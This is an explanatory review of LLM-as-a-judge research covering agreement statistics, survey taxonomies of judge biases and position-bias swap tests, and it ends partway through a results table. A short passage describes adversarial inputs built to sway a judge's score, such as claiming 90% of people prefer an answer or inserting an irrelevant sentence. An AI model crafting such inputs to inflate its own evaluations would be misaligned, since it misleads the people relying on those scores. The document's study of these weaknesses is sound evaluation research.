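# Surveys of LLM-as-a-judge and the problem of single-judge bias

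## How a language model judges text

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. An LLM judge is an LLM used to score, rank or choose between outputs, usually those of other models. This practice, called "LLM-as-a-judge", spread quickly from 2023 on. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, call it the dominant way of evaluating language models.

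People began using language models to judge text because the older methods had problems. Some of those methods count words. BLEU, a metric for translations, and ROUGE, a metric for summaries, measure how many words and short phrases a text shares with a reference text. They need very little computation and give the same score every time, but a good summary gets a poor score if its wording differs from the reference. *Is ChatGPT a Good NLG Evaluator?* (2023) reports that on SummEval, a set of summaries with human ratings, three versions of ROUGE had an average rank correlation with the ratings of only about 0.15 to 0.18. A value of 1 would mean the same ordering as the human raters, and 0 would mean no relation.

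Word matching still works when a question has a short, known answer. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had eleven LLMs and two matching rules mark nine models' answers to 400 trivia questions. One rule counted an answer as right if it contained a reference answer. Its ranking of the nine models had a 0.99 correlation with the human ranking, about the same as GPT-4 Turbo's. Word matching doesn't work for open-ended requests, such as a travel blog post or advice on a job, because there is no reference answer to match.

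The other option was to pay people, which is slow and expensive. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, paid their raters, mostly graduate students, $20 for every 20 questions. They also argued that exam-style tests with fixed answers missed what chatbot users care about. Users strongly preferred models with extra training in conversation, but these models' test scores barely differed from those of the base models they were built from.

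Leaderboards are the most public use of judges' verdicts. In June 2023, Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous chatbots, began to list a GPT-4-graded score beside the users' votes on its leaderboard, as LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) announced. A later test, Arena-Hard, used GPT-4 instead of voters. GPT-4 compared each model's answers to 500 difficult prompts from the site with those of a fixed baseline model, as *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) describes.

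The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) lists several other, less visible uses of judges. A developer can sample many answers to one question and have a judge pick the best. A judge's scores can also serve as the reward that steers a model toward some kinds of answer during training, and judges label training data for new models. An error in a training reward is trained into the model, whereas an error on a leaderboard only misreports the model's quality.

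### From prompt to verdict

Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, give a compact definition:

E ← P(x ⊕ C)

Here x is the item under evaluation and C is its context, typically a prompt template with instructions and sometimes earlier dialogue. The sign ⊕ combines the two into one input. P is the probability distribution over text that the model has learned, and E is the resulting evaluation, which may be a score, a label, a choice or a sentence. The formula does not separate the quality of x from its length, formatting or place in the prompt. All of these are part of the same input, and any of them can change the evaluation. Gu and colleagues therefore add a second definition, in which a layer of checks and constraints surrounds the basic process.

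For example, to compare two answers, Zheng and colleagues used a script that fills a prompt template with the user's question, answer A and answer B. The instructions above these tell the model to act as an impartial judge, to weigh qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names. The model writes a short explanation, then a letter in a fixed format (A or B for the better answer, C for a tie). The script then searches the text for that letter.

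This last step fails surprisingly often. Gu and colleagues point out that "Response 1 is better" and "The better one is response 1" mean the same thing, but a simple search rule may catch only one of them. When Zheng and colleagues tried the small open model Vicuna-13B as a judge in 2023, between 22.5% and 78.8% of its outputs broke the required format, depending on the prompt. Evaluators can restrict the model to valid outputs during generation, but this may reduce the quality of the output. For yes-or-no questions, they can skip the search and use the probability the model assigns to "Yes" as a score between 0 and 1.

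Prompts differ in how much work the judge must do before giving a verdict. *JudgeBench* (2024), a test set for judges, includes one prompt that asks only for the preferred answer and another that has the judge write its own answer first. The choice of prompt can greatly affect accuracy. In one example from Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 correctly calculated the price of a pile of books as $280 when given the problem alone. When judging two wrong answers, $115 and $295, it declared $295 correct and made an arithmetic slip that led to the same figure. On a small set of mathematics questions, GPT-4 accepted wrong answers in 14 of 20 trials with the default prompt, but in only 3 of 20 when the prompt included a reference answer that GPT-4 had produced separately.

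### Formats and set-ups

Li and colleagues distinguish three formats. In pointwise judging, the judge scores one answer alone, say from 1 to 10. In pairwise judging, it chooses the better of two answers, often with a tie as a third option. In listwise judging, it ranks a whole set of answers.

Pointwise judging takes the least compute for large comparisons, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Six models make 15 pairs, and twenty make 190. But pointwise scores can miss small differences, and Zheng and colleagues expected them to shift more than pairwise results when the judge model changes. Gu and colleagues cite evidence that LLMs agree with people more closely when comparing pairs than when giving scores.

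In principle, scores imply pairwise preferences and preferences imply a ranking, but a judge's results in these formats can conflict. Li and colleagues note that a judge may give answer A a 5 and answer B a 4, yet not prefer A when comparing them directly. A judge may also prefer A to B and B to C but not A to C, in which case no ranking fits all its preferences.

Li and colleagues also sort judging systems by who takes part. A single model is easy to deploy and scale, but every verdict carries that model's biases. Using several models, which can work together or compete, gives broader coverage. It also costs more and leaves open how to settle their disagreements. People can also work alongside a model and catch some of its errors, but this loses part of the saving that made LLM judges attractive.

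### The MT-Bench study

The 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues was the first systematic test of the method, and later work still relies on its figures. It introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories from writing to mathematics. Each question has a follow-up, so a model must keep track of a conversation. GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude-v1, Vicuna-13B, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B answered the questions. Then 58 people cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers, while the LLM judges compared all the pairs. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, and if its preference changed with the order, the pair was counted as a tie.

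They defined agreement as the probability that two randomly chosen judges, one of each type, give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. For the first turn of the conversations the results were these:

| Who is compared | Ties counted | Ties left out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 and a human | 66% | 85% |
| Two humans | 63% | 81% |
| Two random judges | 33% | 50% |

On 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 agreed with users 64% of the time when ties were included and 87% when they were excluded. The study's main claim, that GPT-4 agrees with humans as often as humans agree with each other, relies on the results without ties. Those results omit over a third of the comparisons between GPT-4 and humans, reducing the total from 1,343 to 859. The omitted comparisons are those where either judge saw no clear winner or GPT-4 reversed its verdict.

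The comparison with humans also favors GPT-4 more than it appears to, for a reason given in the paper. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three possible pairs of people agrees, so human agreement is a third, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three. Measured against the majority of human votes, with ties counted, GPT-4 reached 67% agreement and an individual human 81%, though the individual's own vote presumably helped to make that majority, which inflates the human figure. Agreement without ties ranged from about 70% when the models compared were of similar strength to nearly 100% when they were very unequal. A judge can therefore do very well on easy pairs and still be of limited help in choosing between two close competitors, which is where a developer most needs one.

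### Agreement and chance

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two judges give the same verdict. It includes agreement by luck, and Cohen's kappa is the usual correction:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

The observed agreement is p_o, and p_e is the agreement expected if each judge assigned labels at random but kept its overall share of each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

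Suppose a human and an LLM judge each mark 100 answers, and each calls 90 correct and 10 wrong:

| | Human: correct | Human: wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge: correct | 82 | 8 |
| Judge: wrong | 8 | 2 |

The judge and the human agree on 84 of 100 answers. Each marked 90 answers correct, so by chance alone they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them, and kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11. The judge flagged only two of the ten answers that the human marked wrong. If each had marked half the answers correct, the same 84% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.68.

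Thakur and colleagues found this problem in real judges in 2024. Llama-3 8B agreed with humans on well over 80% of the trivia answers but scored only 59 out of 100 on Scott's pi, a statistic similar to kappa. Some judges with more than 90% agreement gave a model an overall score more than 10 points away from the score humans gave it.

With chance rates of 33% and 50%, the same correction reduces GPT-4's MT-Bench agreement figures of 66% and 85% to about 0.49 and 0.70. In March and April 2026, Norman and colleagues ran 21 newer judges on the MT-Bench votes, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Raw agreement was between 79% and 85%, and kappa was between 0.38 and 0.51. They attribute the whole gap between the two measures to the correction for chance, but part of it probably arises because their raw figure leaves out ties while their kappa apparently counts them.

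Agreement between model judges and human voters on MT-Bench has hardly changed in three years, although the models have improved. This is probably because the voters disagreed among themselves, and no judge can agree closely with all of them. But on *JudgeBench* pairs, where one answer is objectively correct, Norman and colleagues found a kappa of 0.31 for the 2024 model GPT-4o and 0.84 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

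Small changes in agreement can move kappa a lot. In the small example above, if the human and the judge had agreed on 88 answers instead of 84, with the same totals, kappa would have tripled to 0.33. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) reports a similar case, in which two annotators rated nearly everything 4 or 5 and small fluctuations could swing kappa widely, even below zero. Yet *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) chose kappa because it copes with uneven labels, and reports 0.75 for a Gemini judge against a human consensus, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi. Both positions are defensible, since the correction helps when labels are uneven but breaks down when almost all of them are the same. A kappa is therefore hard to interpret without the label counts.

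### Bias and noise

Judge bias is a systematic shift in a judge's verdicts that comes from something other than the quality of the text. Noise, unlike bias, is variation in verdicts that averages out over repeats of the same judgment.

Neither percentage agreement nor kappa can be used to distinguish the two. Repetition alone can also mislead because, as Norman and colleagues observe, a judge that always picked the first answer would agree with itself perfectly.

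Zheng and colleagues named three biases in 2023. Position bias is favouring an answer because of its place in the prompt, and verbosity bias is favouring a longer answer even when it is no better. All three LLM judges they tested, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, showed both biases, though GPT-4 was much less prone to verbosity bias. Self-enhancement bias is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. GPT-4 and Claude-v1 gave their own answers a higher win rate than humans did, but they also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The researchers concluded that they had too little data to say whether self-enhancement bias existed.

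## What the main surveys cover and how they sort judge biases

Three general surveys of LLM-as-a-judge came out within about two months in late 2024. Gu and colleagues first posted *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* in November and revised it in October 2025. *From Generation to Judgment*, by Dawei Li, Jiang and colleagues, also came out in November. It covers many of the same topics and was published in 2025 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. *LLMs-as-Judges*, by Haitao Li and colleagues, followed in December and lists fourteen judge biases. Zheng and colleagues had named three in 2023. The three surveys share many sources, but each sorts the biases by a different principle, so the same bias can appear under different names and in quite different classes.

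### Three general surveys

Gu and colleagues organize the research around four questions: what an LLM judge is, and how to use, improve and evaluate one. Their main concern is reliability, by which they mean consistent verdicts, robustness and agreement with people. They trace unreliability to the three terms in their basic formula: the model, the text being evaluated and the context. The model may be biased or give different scores to the same text. The text may contain noise or deliberate attempts to trick the judge. Small changes to the context, such as the wording or order of the prompt, can change the verdict.

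The survey covers uses ranging from summarization and document search to finance, law, medicine, essay grading and content moderation. It is less useful for comparing judges across these fields. For example, it reports a kappa of 0.79 for a LLaMA-2 judge that checked clinical notes for internal consistency, and a correlation of 0.83 with human ratings for GPT-4 judges of social role-play. These are different statistics on different tasks, so they don't show which judge was better.

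Gu and colleagues also compare twelve test sets for judges, all from 2023 and 2024. Eleven measure agreement with reference verdicts, and the exception is CALM, a 2024 framework that tests for twelve kinds of bias. Only six of the test sets check for position bias, and only four check for length bias. A developer who picks a judge for its high agreement score may therefore know very little about its biases. Gu and colleagues end their review of the test sets by calling for one benchmark that covers everything.

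The survey lists six challenges: reliability, robustness to attack, the limits of the underlying models, opaque reasoning, the evaluation of the judges themselves, and ethical and social effects. Two of the problems it describes under these headings would not show up in a single test of one judge. The first is drift. A provider may update a model between March and June, and new safety training may cause the June version to mark down an answer that the March version accepted. The second is that a widely used judge that scores one style higher could push developers toward that style, making the outputs of different models more alike.

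Haitao Li and colleagues ask why people use LLM judges, how they use them, where they use them, how to evaluate the judges, and what problems remain. Their definition has more parts than the one in Gu's survey:

(Y, ℰ, F) = E(T, C, X, R)

The evaluation function E takes the type of judging T (pointwise, pairwise or listwise), the criteria C, the item X and, optionally, a reference R, such as a correct answer. It returns a result Y, an explanation ℰ, and feedback F on how to improve the item. Gu and colleagues combine the criteria and the reference into a single context term. Separating them is useful because a reference can greatly change the verdicts, as it did for GPT-4 on the mathematics questions in the MT-Bench study.

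The survey's chapter on testing judges lists datasets by task, including summaries, dialogue, stories, search and recommendation, so it is a practical place to find human labels. For stories, it describes HANNA, in which three people rated each of 1,056 machine-written stories on six criteria, including coherence, surprise and engagement.

Haitao Li and colleagues divide the limitations of judges into biases, adversarial attacks (inputs written to fool the judge) and inherent weaknesses. The weaknesses are outdated knowledge, invented facts and a poor grasp of specialized fields. In their example of outdated knowledge, a judge trained on old data may prefer an answer about COVID-19 based on guidance from 2020 to one based on current guidance from the World Health Organization. The survey doesn't class this as a bias, but the effect is the same for someone who relies on one judge, because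 the judge will tend to repeat the mistake when asked again.

The third survey, by Dawei Li and colleagues, covers what to judge, how to judge, and how to benchmark the judges. It lists six attributes to judge: helpfulness, safety and security, reliability, relevance, logic and overall quality. "Reliability" refers to the text, which should be faithful to the facts and admit uncertainty, whereas in Gu's survey it refers to the judge. The survey gives ten methods for judging, four for training a judge and six for prompting it. It sorts benchmarks into those for general performance, bias, difficult tasks and particular domains.

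They argue that their survey is broader than others, including Gu's, because the others deal with evaluating generated text, whereas LLM judges also help to train models, retrieve documents and guide reasoning. The difference is small, at least since Gu and colleagues revised their survey, because the revised version also covers retrieval, reasoning and the labelling of training data.

Dawei Li and colleagues end with four challenges:

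- bias and vulnerability to attack;
- the use of more computation at the time of judging;
- more complex judging procedures, such as debates between the models under evaluation;
- cooperation between judges and people.

On the second point, they cite work in which longer reasoning made judges more accurate and fairer. But longer reasoning also uses more compute, can make a verdict worse through overthinking, and may be easier to attack. On the last point, they suggest that a judge could select a few cases, such as the difficult ones, for people to judge. That would only work if the judge could recognize the cases it is likely to get wrong, which is hardest when the error is systematic.

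Gu and colleagues call their work a systematic review, but their introduction doesn't describe a search procedure or rules for including papers. The introduction by Haitao Li and colleagues doesn't either. Dawei Li and colleagues use an appendix to describe how they collected papers. Medical researchers who write a systematic review normally report which databases they searched, which terms they used and why they rejected papers. Without this information, a reader can't tell whether a bias has many citations because it is common or because it is easy to study.

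Three surveys that list the same bias also do not amount to three independent findings, because they may rely on the same paper. CALM is among the sources for seven of the eight biases in Gu's classification and for at least eight of the fourteen in Haitao Li's. For two of those fourteen, sentiment bias and refinement-aware bias, it is the only source Haitao Li and colleagues cite for the bias itself. Sentiment bias is a preference for a certain emotional tone, and refinement-aware bias is scoring an answer differently when the judge is told that it has been revised.

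### Surveys of agents as judges

Newer surveys cover agents as judges. An agent here is an LLM that can work through several steps and use tools, for example to run a program or query a database, before it gives a verdict. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons for the shift to agents: ordinary LLM judges have inherent biases, reason in a single shallow pass, and can't check their assessments against the real world. Agent judges are supposed to do better through planning, tools, cooperation between several models, and memory that persists between steps.

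The advantage is clearest for work that has many steps. *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025), a review of these methods, describes agent judges that follow another agent's work, run its code and report which sub-goals it missed. According to the review, an agent judge agreed almost perfectly with the majority vote of human experts on coding tasks, more closely than a lone LLM judge did. Coding suits this approach because a judge can settle many questions about a program by running it, but it has no comparable test for deciding which of two condolence letters is kinder.

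The review also recommends using an ordinary LLM judge for the first screening and an agent judge for the leading candidates and complicated cases. This saves money, but the first judge's biases still affect which answers reach the agent. If the first judge is biased toward long answers and drops a good short one, the agent never evaluates it.

Another survey, *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), compares five agent judges on three benchmarks, using published scores where available and new runs for the rest. The gains from using agents are uneven on preference benchmarks, and the survey concludes that the field needs separate tests of how reliably judges seek evidence. Uneven gains are to be expected, because tools help a judge check whether a claim is true or a program works, and preferences often depend on neither. An agent judge is also built around a language model, and access to a database wouldn't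 obviously stop that model from favouring the first answer it reads.

### How each survey sorts the biases

Gu and colleagues sort biases into two classes by where they occur. Task-agnostic biases affect LLMs in many kinds of work, including judging. The three in the survey are diversity bias (against demographic groups), cultural bias (lower scores for expressions from unfamiliar cultures) and self-enhancement bias, the survey's term for self-preference. Judgment-specific biases either occur only in judging or matter a great deal there. These include position, length, style, concreteness and compassion-fade bias. Concreteness bias is a preference for specific details, such as figures, citations and technical terms, even if they are wrong. Compassion-fade bias is the effect of telling the judge which model wrote which answer.

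Haitao Li and colleagues have four classes:

- Presentation-related: position bias and verbosity bias.
- Social-related: authority bias, the bandwagon effect (siding with the majority), compassion-fade bias and diversity bias.
- Content-related: sentiment bias, token bias (favouring words that were frequent in the training data) and context bias, which includes the influence of examples in the prompt and of cultural setting.
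- Cognitive-related: overconfidence, self-enhancement bias, refinement-aware bias, distraction by irrelevant details, and a failure to notice logical fallacies.

Dawei Li and colleagues use a simpler division, based on which judges have the bias. They write that some biases are consistent across all LLM judges, such as a preference for answers that are longer, well formatted or authoritative-looking. Others come from an individual judge's own preferences or knowledge. Their examples are egocentric bias, another name for self-preference, and preference leakage, which means favouring a model because it was trained on data from the judge or a closely related model. Neither of the other two surveys has an entry for preference leakage. Li and colleagues put position bias in neither group, but discuss it in the chapter on methods as the problem that swapping the two answers is supposed to solve.

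The table shows where each survey puts five of the most studied biases.

| Bias | Gu and colleagues | Haitao Li and colleagues | Dawei Li and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Position | Judgment-specific | Presentation-related | Outside the classification, under prompting methods |
| Length | Judgment-specific | Presentation-related, as "verbosity bias" | Common to all judges |
| Style | Judgment-specific, including emotional tone | No entry of its own; tone is content-related, as "sentiment bias" | Common to all judges (formatting only) |
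| Authority | Judgment-specific, as part of "concreteness bias" | Social-related | Common to all judges |
| Self-preference | Task-agnostic, as "self-enhancement bias" | Cognitive-related, as "self-enhancement bias" | Particular to individual judges, as "egocentric bias" |

Some of these differences are only in name. Length bias and verbosity bias are nearly the same, as are self-enhancement bias and egocentric bias. Other differences in name also change what the category includes. Authority bias covers references to experts and well-known sources, while concreteness bias also covers precise numbers and jargon. *Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026), a paper on using LLM judges to monitor legal compliance, summarizes Gu's two classes but replaces concreteness bias with "authority bias" and leaves out compassion fade. Someone who read only this summary wouldn't learn that Gu's classification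 includes a preference for unsupported numbers.

Style has the least settled definition of the five. Haitao Li and colleagues mention formats and styles when they define presentation-related biases, but then describe only position and verbosity. Gu and colleagues put emojis, which change how an answer looks, in the same category as a cheerful tone, which changes how it sounds. Readers therefore need to know what the researchers changed in the answers to interpret a result on "style bias".

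Two surveys define compassion fade differently. Gu and colleagues say the bias appears when the judge sees the models' names, for instance if an answer gets a higher score because it is labeled "gpt-4", while Haitao Li and colleagues say it appears when the names are hidden. Both compare judging with and without names, but they disagree on which condition is normal. Gu's definition makes more sense for an evaluator, since a model's name is not part of the quality of its answer.

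The surveys don't agree on what counts as a bias. Gu and colleagues separate biases, which appear mainly in naturally occurring text, from adversarial attacks, which are designed to change the score. Their examples of attacks include telling the judge that 90% of people prefer an answer and adding a meaningless sentence about an assistant's love of pasta. Haitao Li and colleagues classify both as biases, calling the first the bandwagon effect and the second distraction bias. The distinction depends on someone's intention, which makes no difference to the verdict. But it does matter for how often a problem will occur, because few ordinary answers come with a claim about what 90% of people think, whereas every pairwise comparison has a first and a second answer and so is open to position bias.

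One change to an answer can also trigger several biases. Suppose a researcher adds two citations and a statistic to an answer to test for authority bias. The answer is now also longer and more concrete, and it may look more polished. If the judge's score goes up, the cause could be authority bias, length bias, concreteness bias or style bias. If the citations are real and relevant, the answer may simply have improved. Gu and colleagues raise this problem of confounding, noting that GPT-4 may prefer its own answers to those of GPT-3.5 because of self-enhancement bias or because its answers are better.

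### Problems with the classes

The three classifications are compatible in principle because they sort biases by different criteria. Self-preference, for example, can be task-agnostic, cognitive and particular to individual judges at once. But each scheme includes some biases that don't fit its own categories well.

Position bias is hard to place in Gu and colleagues' scheme. They call it a classic example of a judgment-specific bias, but in their chapter on challenges they treat it as a case of LLMs' general sensitivity to the wording and order of a prompt. Haitao Li and colleagues likewise describe it as common in human decisions and in other kinds of machine learning. It counts as judgment-specific only because the definition also includes biases that significantly affect judging. Diversity bias could fit that definition too, since a judge that marks down answers in a minority dialect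 is judging badly.

Gu and colleagues treat self-enhancement bias, a judge's preference for its own output, as task-agnostic because of related findings on "source bias" in document retrieval and question answering, where systems tend to favour machine-written text. But a judge could prefer machine-written text in general without preferring its own, and that general preference would not favour either side when both answers come from LLMs.

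Haitao Li's survey classifies biases by both their causes and the way they appear, but biases that look alike can have different causes. The survey calls authority bias "social" because it resembles the way people defer to experts. But a judge may favour text with citations because such text was usually better in its training data. The bias would then have more in common with token bias, which the survey lists under content. The term "self-enhancement" comes from social psychology, where it describes people who rate themselves more favourably than they rate others. It is a convenient label for a pattern in a language model's scores, but it doesn't explain the pattern. Dawei Li and colleagues recognize this gap and call for more research on root causes, using judges' preference for their own text as the example.

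Their own division, between biases that all judges share and biases of individual judges, is the most useful one for anyone relying on a single judge. An evaluator can replace a model that has its own bias or combine it with others, but if all models share the bias, adding judges will repeat the mistake. However, "consistent across all LLM judges" is a strong claim, and the degree of a bias can differ greatly between judges even when its direction is the same, as verbosity bias did in the MT-Bench study. Position bias would be hard to place in either group because many judges have it, but Gu and colleagues cite early work in which GPT-4 tended to favour the first answer and ChatGPT the second.

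None of the lists is complete, and they may never be. *BiasScope* (2026), which presents a method for detecting judge biases automatically, argues that manual searches are too limited to cover the full range systematically. Researchers find the biases they think to test, and they think first of the ones they know from human psychology or can produce with a simple edit, which may be why the lists contain so many of both. The number of entries also depends on how finely a list divides the biases. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tests twelve and counts gender and race separately, while the older surveys put both under diversity. Self-preference is not among the twelve, perhaps partly because a simple edit, such as adding a citation, can't change which model wrote an answer.

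### Which biases will better models cure?

Gu and colleagues seem to contradict themselves about which class of bias is harder to fix. When they introduce the two classes, they write that task-agnostic biases are "more difficult to address" because they are inherent in the models. They later write that judgment-specific biases are "more difficult to resolve naturally" as the underlying models improve. The first passage is also confusing because one sentence begins with "the former", which grammatically refers to the task-agnostic biases, but the sentence only makes sense if it is about the judgment-specific ones.

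The two statements are best read as concerning different remedies, in which case they don't contradict each other. On this reading, the survey implies that judgment-specific biases (position, length, style and concreteness) should persist in new models until somebody works on them directly, by changing the prompt, the format or the judge's training. Task-agnostic biases (demographic, cultural and self-preference) should shrink as models improve in general, and an evaluator can do little about them in the meantime.

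The survey cites no evidence for either prediction, and some of its material counts against them. To avoid self-preference, it recommends against having a model judge its own output, which evaluators can do without waiting for a better model. Gu and colleagues call this a stopgap, since the best available judge may be the model under evaluation. That objection is fair, but it shows at most that the remedy isn't always available.

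The judgment-specific biases also differ greatly in how easily an evaluator can deal with them. To deal with position bias, an evaluator can reverse the order of two answers without changing either of them. There is no equivalent for length or concreteness. Testing whether a judge prefers an answer for its length requires shortening or expanding it, which may change its quality. Given these differences, progress probably won't affect all the biases in this class in the same way.

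In the survey's own small experiment, GPT-4-turbo resisted position and length bias much better than GPT-3.5-turbo. This contradicts the prediction that such biases won't fade with general progress, unless OpenAI had trained GPT-4-turbo specifically for judging. Newer reasoning models such as o3-mini did somewhat worse than GPT-4-turbo on position bias, which fits the prediction.

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, which reports a larger test from March 2026, concludes that bias is widespread regardless of how capable the underlying model is. The test covers both classes of bias, including gender and race from one and position, length, authority and concreteness from the other. Most of the judges showed many kinds of severe bias. Even strong ones, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a model trained to score answers, were highly susceptible to several.

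This conclusion is tentative because Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in early 2025 and the Skywork model is small, so neither shows what the best models of late 2026 would do. Strong models may also have the same bias as weak ones but to a lesser degree. To test Gu's predictions properly, researchers would have to give the same altered answers to successive generations of one model family and compare how fast the two classes of bias decline.

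Self-preference would be hard to interpret even then. When a model improves, its own answers usually improve too, so preferring them is more often correct. Its raw preference for its own answers could therefore rise while its bias falls. Separating the two requires comparing the model's judgments with an independent measure of quality.

More generally, better models may not remove the task-agnostic biases, because they will have learned partly from judges that have them. Gu and colleagues warn that a judge's biases can spread and grow when developers train new models on its verdicts. If today's judges give lower scores to unfamiliar dialects, models trained on those scores may learn to avoid the dialects, and may then mark them down when they act as judges themselves.

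## Position bias and the order of the answers

An evaluator can test a judge for position bias without any human labels. The swap test has four steps:

1. Write a prompt with the question and two answers, X in the first slot and Y in the second.
2. Record the judge's verdict.
3. Write a second prompt with Y first and X second, change nothing else, and record the new verdict.
4. Translate both verdicts from slots back into answers and compare them.

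When a judge compares answers X and Y twice, with X in the first slot and then with the order swapped, it chooses X both times by picking the first slot and then the second. If it picks the first slot both times, it has chosen X and then Y, although neither answer has changed.

Three measures summarize the results. Position consistency is the share of pairs in which the judge chooses the same answer in both orders. The conflict rate is the share in which the two verdicts disagree. Preference fairness measures which slot the judge favours when they disagree. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs with these results:

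| Judge's choices | Pairs |
| --- | --- |
| Same answer in both orders | 60 |
| First slot both times | 30 |
| Second slot both times | 10 |

Consistency is 60%, the conflict rate is 40%, and the net lean is 30 − 10 = 20 points toward the first slot. The formula for preference fairness comes from Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), whose *Judging the Judges: A Systematic Study of Position Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* shares its main title with the trivia study by Thakur and colleagues:

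PF_raw = (rcn × irr) − (pcn × ipr)

Here rcn is the number of pairs in which the judge picked the second slot twice, and irr is their share of all inconsistent pairs. pcn and ipr are the same quantities for the first slot. In the example, PF_raw is 10 × 0.25 − 30 × 0.75 = −20. Rescaling it to run from −1 (always the first slot) to 1 (always the second) gives −0.20. The raw score always simplifies to rcn − pcn.

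A judge can be inconsistent without leaning toward either position. If the 40 inconsistent pairs had split evenly, with 20 favoring each position, the lean would be zero, but 40 verdicts would still depend on the order of the answers.

Papers differ in how they count ties when they measure position bias. *LLMAdBench* (2026) treats a tie as consistent if it is still a tie after the answers are swapped. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a test of research ideas, counts a pair as order-sensitive if either order produces a tie. A judge that calls many ties in both orders would therefore look stable by the first rule and unstable by the second.

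Some conflicts could also be random noise. To check, Shi and colleagues gave judges the same prompt three times with the randomness setting turned up. The better judges gave their most common verdict over 95% of the time, which is far too often for chance to explain all their conflicts.

### Early results

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, showed how much the order of the answers could matter. They had ChatGPT and GPT-4 compare Vicuna-13B's answers to 80 questions with those of ChatGPT or Alpaca-13B. The prompt told the judge not to let the order affect its judgment.

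| Judge | Vicuna-13B's opponent | Vicuna wins when first | Vicuna wins when second | Conflict rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 2.5% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 51.3% | 23.8% | 46.3% |
| ChatGPT | Alpaca-13B | 37.5% | 90% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4 | Alpaca-13B | 92.5% | 92.5% | 5.0% |

With ChatGPT as the judge, Vicuna-13B beat ChatGPT on 66 of the 80 questions when Vicuna's answers came second, but on only two when they came first. Testing only one order could therefore have made either model look like the clear winner. In the last row, Vicuna's win rate is the same in both positions even though four verdicts changed, so comparing win rates alone would have missed those changes.

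In their MT-Bench study, Zheng and colleagues tested judges on pairs of very similar answers, which GPT-3.5 had produced by answering the same question twice. GPT-3.5 as a judge favoured the first answer in 50% of the pairs and the second in 1.2%. Wang's ChatGPT judge, also a version of GPT-3.5, leaned heavily toward the second. The prompts may explain the difference, since Wang and colleagues asked for a score for each answer and Zheng and colleagues asked for a choice. GPT-4 was consistent on 65% of Zheng's pairs, and Claude-v1 on only 23.8%.

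Part of Claude-v1's bias toward the first answer came from the assistants' names rather than their order. It favoured the first answer in 75% of pairs under the default prompt, but in only 11.2% when Zheng and colleagues renamed the assistants. The researchers suspected that position bias came from the training data or from the way these models process text from left to right, but they didn't test either explanation.

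Shi and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 15 judges and more than 150,000 verdicts. The judges compared answers to MT-Bench questions and to questions from DevBench, a set of software development tasks. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were consistent on 82% of pairs and GPT-4o on 76%. Claude 3 Haiku was consistent on 57% of pairs on MT-Bench and only 23% on DevBench, where its inconsistent verdicts nearly always favoured the answer shown second.

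The direction of a judge's bias also varied between tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed almost no bias on MT-Bench (0.01) but clearly favored the second slot on DevBench (0.22). GPT-4 went from 0.02 to −0.13, which favors the first slot. An evaluator therefore can't measure a judge's bias on one task and subtract it from the results on another.

### Close answers

Position matters most when the answers are close in quality. In the Wang study, GPT-4's conflict rate was 5% when it compared Vicuna-13B with the weaker Alpaca-13B, but 46.3% when it compared Vicuna-13B with ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues also found that swapping the answers often changed the verdict when GPT-4's scores for them were within one point of each other, but that verdicts were fairly stable when the scores were three or more points apart.

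Shi and colleagues found the same relation across their judges, and found that the length of the answers and the prompt had very little effect on consistency. But this relation between quality gap and consistency follows partly from how they measure the gap. They use the distance of a model's win rate from 50%, and count an inconsistent pair as half a win. A judge that is consistent on only 60% of pairs therefore can't produce a win rate above 80% or below 20%, whatever the quality of the answers, so large gaps appear only where consistency is high.

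A 2026 comparison by Norman and colleagues supports the relation without this problem. They measured the flip rate (another name for the conflict rate) on MT-Bench and on JudgeBench, whose correct answers are hard to identify. Llama 3.3 70B flipped on 7.7% of the MT-Bench pairs and 25.3% of the JudgeBench pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which usually find the correct answer on JudgeBench, flipped less often there than on MT-Bench. The flip rate seems to depend on how large the difference between the answers looks to the judge, since two answers can differ greatly in correctness and still look alike to a judge that can't solve the problem.

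### Judges of 2025 and 2026

Norman and colleagues tested successive models from the same companies on the same pairs, so their results are the best evidence on whether the bias has shrunk. These are the flip rates for nine of the judges:

| Judge | Released | MT-Bench | *JudgeBench* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 13.7% | 19.6% |
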